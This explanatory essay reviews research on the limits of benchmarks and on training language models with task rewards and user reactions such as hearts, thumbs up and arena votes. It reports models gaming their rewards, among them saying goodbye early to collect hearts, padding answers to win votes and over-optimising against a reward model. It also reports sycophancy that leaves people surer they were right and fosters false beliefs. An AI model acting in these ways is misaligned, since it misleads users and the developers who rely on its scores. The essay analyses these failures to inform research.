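A benchmark with sound tests and no leaks can still test the wrong things. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in what benchmarks cover. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns and gives each a short label. They fed the questions from ten common benchmarks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded how active each pattern was compared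 with the average pattern.

A few concepts dominated the benchmarks, including discussion of English Premier League football. The least covered included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play and discussing something the user has written. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, about 1% of the total, including some legal ones. A model could therefore get much worse at role-play, feedback on drafts and legal questions, which users often bring to assistants, without scoring lower on any of the ten benchmarks.

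This is a rough map. The concepts are labeled automatically, so some labels may be wrong, and many concepts don't belong in a given benchmark. A language model used in the study judged between 5% and 35% of the Llama concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. The ten benchmarks are also older ones that test facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, but not agent work.

Uneven coverage also affects the average score. Bohacek and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which a model scored 54% overall but from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. Someone who mainly needs help with the weakest topic would get half the overall accuracy.

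People raised the same doubt about Gemini 4 within a day of its announcement. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covers a report, disputed by Google, that the model did worse in real-world use than its high scores implied. Such complaints are weak evidence, since nobody has counted the tasks the model did well. But Google can't rebut them with more benchmark scores if the complaint is that the benchmarks contain the wrong tasks. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising a score than for deciding which one is worth raising.

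### What training on tasks alone omits

A model trained only on task scores may lose the qualities they leave out, or never acquire them. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with

reward = accuracy + format.

The accuracy term rewarded verifiably correct answers to mathematics, code and logic problems, and the format term checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit reward models in long training runs.

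The training succeeded by its own measure, raising the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was of limited use for writing and open-ended questions. The reward provided no incentive to improve in these areas. A correct number, for example, earned the same point whether the working was in English, Chinese or a mixture.

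For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a third term to the reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Task performance fell slightly, but DeepSeek accepted this because people found the reasoning easier to read. This is one of the few cases where a developer has reported giving up some correctness for readability.

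DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 samples, including writing and other work without an answer key, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It added a preference reward for helpfulness only after that, and used it for just the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The survey suggests that DeepSeek also waited because the model's reasoning had to be secure before it could withstand a less reliable reward.

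DeepSeek built this preference reward with some care, but it could still be gamed. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, compared each pair of answers four times with their order shuffled. The team kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length. R1 therefore doesn't support using either signal alone, because the task reward produced the mathematical skill but left the writing poor, and the preference reward was safe only in small amounts.

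### From the model's score to the user's result

People also have to be able to use what a model knows. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a patient at home, such as someone with a sudden severe headache, then chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

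The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | A relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | about 69% |
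| Simulated patient, after talking to a model | 60.7% |
| Human participant, after talking to a model | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

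The table shows two separate losses. About 26 points were lost between the full scenario and the conversation, largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

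A further 34 points or more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants listed 1.3, and 39% of those were correct. They were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions, and we can hardly expect people with no medical training to do much better from a list.

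Ordinary tests did not predict how well people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios given to people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients did better and more consistently than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores.

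The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were imagining an illness, so they could not report symptoms missing from the description, and they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient. The exact losses therefore don't carry over to current assistants. But a higher exam score would not, by itself, show that the losses have shrunk, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time and almost all the room for improvement was in the conversation.

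Something similar may happen in software. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks unaided. METR thinks the slowdown is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

### Qualities without an automatic check

Programs can already check some of what a test score leaves out, but they often can't check what matters most to the user.

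| Quality | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Readable explanation | Language, length, required sections | Whether this reader can follow it |
| Maintainable code | Formatting, known bad patterns | Whether the design suits the project |
| Honest account of the work | Whether a test file has changed | Whether the summary leaves a fair impression |
| Finding out what the user needs | Whether the model asked a question | Whether it asked the right one |
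| Advice about a personal choice | Whether the facts in it are correct | Whether it gives good counsel to this person |
| Good writing | Word count, metre, banned phrases | Whether it is any good |

Some of the qualities in the last column could be made checkable with enough effort. Bean and colleagues in effect built a check for useful medical advice, but it took seven doctors, ten scenarios and 2,400 responses from participants. That process is far too slow and expensive for scoring the millions of answers a model writes in training. A language model can grade the same qualities against a rubric in seconds, but its grade is still a judgement, and a model in training can learn to exploit it, as DeepSeek found with its preference reward.

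## What happened when models were trained on what people liked?

No program can check whether a model is warm, tactful or good company, so a developer who wants those qualities may train on people's reactions. Meta has described two such efforts with users of its products. In the second stage of RSI Arena, ten AI agents received the votes on the models they had trained and could use those votes for further training. In all three cases, most of the retrained models scored better on the reaction they were meant to improve. Other effects were mixed, and some of the best-known numbers have less to do with people's preferences than they seem to.

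### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a training reward. People leave a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, but hearts seemed to go with lasting satisfaction. Among new users, giving hearts to ten percentage points more of their first-day replies went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

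The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million real replies to predict which would get a heart from users. To test it, they had it score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in an A/B test. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone and style.

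They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness reward came from expert annotators' comparisons of answers. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
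| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this is good evidence that training on a reaction produces more of it. The 28% rise is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% rise runs from 0.7% to 19% and is probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts.

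Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the heavier weight's drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts in about 56% of comparisons, a noticeable loss. The lighter weight's drop of 0.07 points means they would prefer it in about 52%, which is very little. Both figures describe annotators' preferences, and the researchers report no task benchmarks, so the experiment can't show whether the model became worse at mathematics or code.

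A plausible cause of the small rise in safety violations is that the predictor gave low scores even to proper refusals, since people seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering unsafe examples out of the predictor's training data barely helped. Tripling the weight on hearts did not raise violations any further.

The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by only 1% or 2%. The team had checked in advance that the predictor's scores hardly depended on length.

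### Why farewells paid

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed. They are probably rating the whole conversation, but the heart is attached to the last reply, which is often a goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart.

The predictor learned this association but could not determine whether users gave hearts because of the goodbyes. The assistant then learned to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the highly scored reply said it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them.

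The reward scored one reply at a time, so the model was not penalized for ending a conversation early. The A/B test had a similar weakness because it counted hearts per reply. If a user leaves one heart in a conversation of ten replies, the rate is 10%. If the model ends the conversation after eight replies and the user still leaves one heart, the rate rises to 12.5%, a relative increase of 25%. Hearts per user would have been a better measure, as would the share of users who came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts, but the published results include neither.

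The word "bye" explains little of the gain in hearts. The share of replies containing it rose by about two percentage points, and if those replies were twice as likely as others to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. The remaining 26 points would have to come from elsewhere, such as the more cheerful tone or other ways of closing a conversation. At the lighter weight, "bye" had already nearly tripled, but Han and colleagues found no repetitive goodbyes.

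### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's other effort lasted much longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people chat for entertainment and company. This product differs from an assistant. Its replies averaged about 40 to 70 tokens, and a character may be good company even if it can't do tasks such as solving equations.

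For each version, the team collected recent conversations, asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and fitted a reward model to their choices. That model supplied the main training reward. Signals from ordinary users played a smaller part. The team used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

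After the public launch, the team ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version against the one it would replace. Engagement breadth is the average share of the week's periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The last two columns below show how often each of two reward models rated the new version's replies above the old one's.

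| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model trained on user traffic | Reward model trained on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
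| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions raised both the breadth and the depth of engagement. Version 8 raised only depth and version 12 only breadth, so Nie and colleagues' report that seven versions raised engagement is correct for each measure separately. For each measure, five of the seven gains were statistically significant.

Some of these gains came from new features rather than training. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about the same as the version's total gain. The team attributes version 10's gain mainly to a change that let characters send pictures without being asked. New features don't explain the later gains as well, especially those in depth, and one controlled comparison supports the idea that training contributed. When the same starting model was trained with reinforcement learning, prompts from the latest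 version's conversations led to 10.6% more depth than prompts from earlier versions.

### The version that overfitted

Version 12 is a clear case of over-optimisation in a live product. The reward model trained on user traffic gave it the highest win rate of any version, 70.7%, but the one trained on internal traffic scored its predecessor higher. Real users also engaged slightly less deeply with it. According to Nie and colleagues, training had pushed the model towards replies the reward model could no longer score reliably.

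The team responded with a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They say later versions followed it, but version 14 reached 68.1% with the user-traffic model and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well, so a high win rate alone is a poor warning. Version 12 stands out because the two reward models disagreed sharply about it, although a single failure is weak evidence for any rule.

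The reward models had overestimated progress from the start. Across versions 2 to 7, the reward model predicted that each new version would be preferred to the last in 56.3% of comparisons on average, but human judges preferred it in only 51.3%. Measured from an even 50% split, the advantage human judges saw was about a fifth of the predicted one.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in October's live chats 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Its successor, which was also trained on October's data, reached 64.4%. A developer who relies on preferences has to keep collecting them, partly because each new version of the assistant writes replies that weren't in the old reward model's training data.

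### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, after finding four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor favours wordy answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The team connects this with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.
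- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

The first two biases are probably the most dangerous in training. Reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same prompt, and those replies share the same earlier turns and usually the same use, so a bias towards certain earlier turns or uses will largely cancel out. But the replies being compared can include both a question and a wordy answer, or both a goodbye and a reply that keeps the conversation going. The bias about uses could still do harm if a model learned to steer ordinary chats towards romance.

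Unwanted habits can also grow without being rewarded. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to earlier turns in the training conversations, whose style models copy, and they began cleaning the prompts as well.

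### Did the characters lose skill?

Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored well below Meta's own Llama 70B assistant on some task benchmarks. It scored 50.5% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Llama. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The gaps were smaller elsewhere, including four points on the MMLU exam and three on grade-school mathematics.

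The order of events doesn't fit well with the idea that training for engagement caused these losses. Version 2 scored 35.4% on MATH, and the score rose to 50.5% by version 7 and 58.7% by version 14, while engagement was also rising. By version 14, the MMLU score had reached 84.5%, slightly above Llama's. The exception is Python programming, where the MBPP score fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, though the score on HumanEval, another programming test, was the same in both.

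The team had mixed Llama's own post-training data into each version to protect these skills, so the scores reflect the combined effect of that data and the training for engagement. They suggest that a developer can spend a year training a model for engagement without a general collapse in its skills, provided that some of the training still teaches them.

The model also became better at staying in character. On internal tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% by version 15. Annotators had marked such violations and rewritten the replies, so the gains came from these corrections as well as from training on what people liked overall.

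### Ten agents and their votes

The agents in Stage 2 of RSI Arena had to find out for themselves what voters wanted. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, including both answers and the vote, plus three more days, about 500 GPU-hours and $150 of credit. New voters then compared the retrained models. NVIDIA's unchanged version served as a reference in both rounds. The table gives each model's style-controlled rating minus NVIDIA's.

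| Agent | How it used the votes | Median answer, tokens | Gap to NVIDIA's version | Change in benchmark progress | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Copied preferred answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | +4 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Copied preferred answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | +1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | −18 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
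| Muse Spark 1.3 | Copied preferred answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | +3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | +3 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | −1 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Copied preferred answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | −2 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote corrected answers | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | +11 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
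| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | +4 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version, and the median gain was 28 points. This is weaker evidence of a general improvement than it sounds, because all ten gaps depend on the rating of NVIDIA's version, which had a margin of error of about 105 points either way in the first round and about 50 in the second. If that rating was too high by chance in the first round, every other model would seem to have caught up in the second.

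The DeepSeek agent's gain is too large to explain this way, since its model rose from last of the ten to third. Much of the change was in the length of the model's answers. The model gained 305 points on NVIDIA's version without style control, but 172 with it. The old answers were often too short to be useful, though, so some of the added length was probably an improvement. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, also rose from 14.9% to 26.9%.

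Some agents pursued the votes directly. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to make replies longer. Another chose its prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did. But longer answers didn't always score better. Kimi's model wrote longer answers and lost 13 points, while Step's gained 98 without changing its answer length. The votes also helped agents find real faults, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition.

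Task performance hardly changed, with a median change in benchmark progress of two points. Scores on tests of chat and instruction following typically rose four to six points, while scores on tests of code and academic knowledge fell two to four. Across the ten models, the change in benchmark progress and the change in voters' ratings had a correlation of −0.19. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the data show no sign that the two improved together but don't rule it out.

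### The model that did not train on its votes

The result that looks like the strongest warning against training on votes came from the MiniMax agent, the only agent that did not train on its votes. Its model gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on benchmarks, and the model's score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agent fine-tuned the model on the model's own answers to public prompts, and in the last round on mathematics problems with checkable solutions.

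Much of the benchmark loss came from the answer format. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of the model's 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, up from 80 before. The loss of safety is more serious, and votes can't have caused it through training. The agent chose its final model by its accuracy on math problems, which would not show a change in how it handled harmful requests.

This agent wasn't trained on any votes, yet it gained more with voters than seven of the nine agents that were. Extra training time may therefore explain a good part of what the others gained. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the additional time and resources. A clean test would give a second copy of each agent the same three days but no votes.

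Harmful help, as measured by StrongREJECT, rose by no more than half a point in any of the nine models trained on votes, and it fell in six. But MiMo got much worse on BBQ, a test of social bias, where its score dropped from 84.7% to 56.5%. Some BBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the text gives no basis for choosing, and the retrained model named one of them more often. Voters may well prefer a definite answer to "it isn't possible to tell", which would explain the change. This is only a guess, because the result comes from a single run that mixed votes with several other kinds of data.

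The GPT-6 Astra agent had the best results overall and used its votes least directly. It read 170 of its comparisons, wrote 76 corrected answers and briefly trained the model on them, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the earlier version. The answers became about 40% shorter, benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%, and the model stayed level with NVIDIA's version in the ratings. The method may explain part of this result, but the agent had also trained the best model in Stage 1, so it may just be better at training models.

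### A different shortcut for each signal

These experiments differ too much in product, scale and design to compare their gains directly. Their shortcuts are easier to compare because each one results from the circumstances in which people react. *PushGen*, a system that writes push notifications for videos, is another example.

| Signal | When people give it | Shortcut it rewards |
|---|---|---|
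| Hearts | At the end of a pleasant chat | Saying goodbye |
| Thumbs up | After a concrete answer | Answering at length when a question would be better |
| Arena votes | When one of two answers looks fuller | Writing more |
| Clicks on notifications | When a famous name or a number catches the eye | Adding names and numbers that the video doesn't support |

*PushGen* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning on clicks can amplify people's attraction to celebrities and figures until the notifications no longer match their videos. Its developers therefore postponed this training and used predicted clicks only to choose between notifications the model had already written.

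Blocking one shortcut does not stop an assistant from finding another. Han and colleagues made sure that their predictor did not favour long replies, but their assistant learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. Developers can look for likely shortcuts beforehand by asking when and why people give a reaction, and by checking which words and habits are unusually common in the replies that receive it. The link between "bye" and hearts was already in the training data, and a simple word count would have revealed it.

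## Do people's votes track their own interests?

A heart or an arena vote records how somebody feels about an answer soon after reading it, not whether they are still glad of it a month later or whether it left them better off. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him write an angry message to his brother. He likes the draft, gives it a thumbs up and sends it. He may regret it a week later, when his brother has stopped answering his calls. Or the assistant may have persuaded him that his brother was to blame, so that he never regrets sending the message even though he has lost a relationship that mattered to him.

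These three things align in much everyday work. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works. The three are more likely to diverge when the result takes longer to appear, or when the person never sees what would have happened otherwise.

### Help that programmers liked and help that saved them time

An early test involved programming assistants, which at the time mostly suggested code for people to use. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI and averaged 400 seconds per task. The others had a model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

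| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Code completions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b saved people nearly as much time as GPT-3.5, but they liked it less than CodeLlama-7b, which saved them no time. In more than half of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's completions, people complained that the completions didn't fit the context, for example because they were in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', and several people mentioned the wait, although it had no significant effect on their performance.

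Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. The evidence is weak, because it depends on one model whose acceptance rate didn't match its effect on performance, with perhaps 50 to 70 users. Neither the time that model saved nor the difference between its acceptance rate and CodeLlama-7b's was statistically significant. Whether people kept a completion agreed better with performance than whether they first accepted it. Completions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely to remain in people's code a minute after they accepted them.

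Benchmark scores tracked users' speed somewhat better, though they exaggerated the differences between models. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on the HumanEval benchmark than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users finished tasks 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

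### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how long their own work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

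Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

A developer can't do the same task twice, so the developers had nothing to compare their impression with. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%, so both groups of outside experts were further from the truth than the developers. This weakens the case for replacing users' judgement with that of experts.

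The slowdown was measured in early 2025, and METR has had trouble measuring the effect of AI since then. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. It thought the true gains were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed the tasks where people expected AI to help most.

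This refusal is some evidence in favour of users' judgement, since people turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing in order to keep their tools. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That comfort is a real benefit, but completion times don't measure it. A developer who takes longer with AI but ends the day less tired may have good reason to prefer it, even if they wrongly believe it makes them faster.

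Self-reports have become more enthusiastic. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between feeling and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the other respondents were echoing the optimism of people around them.

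### Advice that left people surer of themselves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels, where a bad answer can also affect somebody outside the conversation. Across 11 models, answers to requests for advice endorsed the user's past or planned actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. For 2,000 posts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

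The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves as the person the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the supportive version on seven-point scales.

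| Effect of supportive rather than critical advice | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

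People gave better ratings to advice that made them less likely to apologise, and they trusted its source more. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after supportive advice. Neither the warmth of the advice's tone nor telling people it came from an AI changed this effect, although people trusted the same words less when they were attributed to an AI rather than a person.

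The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments but also the hardest to interpret. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable, whatever the user had done, according to the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some participants must have been in the right, and the critical chatbot gave them the worse advice. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from unearned criticism.

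The imagined disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but the participants had nothing at stake. None of the experiments followed up with participants to see whether they made amends or were glad of the advice. The experiments show that people like advice that strengthens their belief that they are right, even when others think they are wrong. It is reasonable to infer that such advice leaves people worse off, but nobody has measured this yet.

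### Conversations that people rated highly

Researchers at Anthropic used automated classifiers to look for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations in which the assistant could give the user false beliefs, the user left moral judgements to the assistant, or the assistant took over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message in a romance. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of serious false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

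The team then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was the same across topics, so more generous ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it.

Comparing conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already is more revealing. Ratings were again above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because they had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and most still believed in them. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's judgement in ways that conflicted with their own values. People who had sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote things like "it wasn't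 me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The low ratings in the second group partly reflect how the classifiers identified those cases, which was often by the user's regret. The classifiers would have missed users who regretted a message but never came back to say so. The high ratings in the first group are harder to dismiss, and they show a limit of any plan that relies on asking people later, because someone who was misled and hasn't found out will be just as satisfied a month later as on the day.

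These ratings are also limited because a thumbs up applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers was less biased than the raw ratings, but it did not do much to discourage disempowering answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, using the model's score to choose the best of up to 32 responses did not change the share of disempowering ones much in either direction.

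### Do people notice flattery?

People often dislike flattery when they recognise it, as the public complaints about OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. In the Community Alignment data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, annotators marked down validation of users' unsupported claims about themselves by a margin of 7.7 points. Flattery is easy to recognise in such cases, for example when an assistant compliments a user who claims without evidence to be a gifted investor.

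Some voters became less careful when more was at stake. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for validating answers rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 points when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only played the part of the user, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. People with a serious problem of their own may especially want to hear that they are handling it well, while people acting the part may find it easier to be sensible. The prompts and instructions also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

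People have difficulty recognizing sycophancy. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought it more objective were more strongly influenced by it. A stream of compliments is easy to notice, but a well-argued case for the user's side looks like an independent opinion. Public complaints are therefore useful for detecting crude sycophancy, but they are a poor way to detect the kind that changes people's minds.

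### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. By the company's own figures, GPT-5 was the better assistant. It solved 74.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, and it gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users found the new model curt and cold and wanted the old one back. Some wrote about GPT-4o as though they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and the company soon did so. On 15 August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said it had found no rise in sycophancy in its tests.

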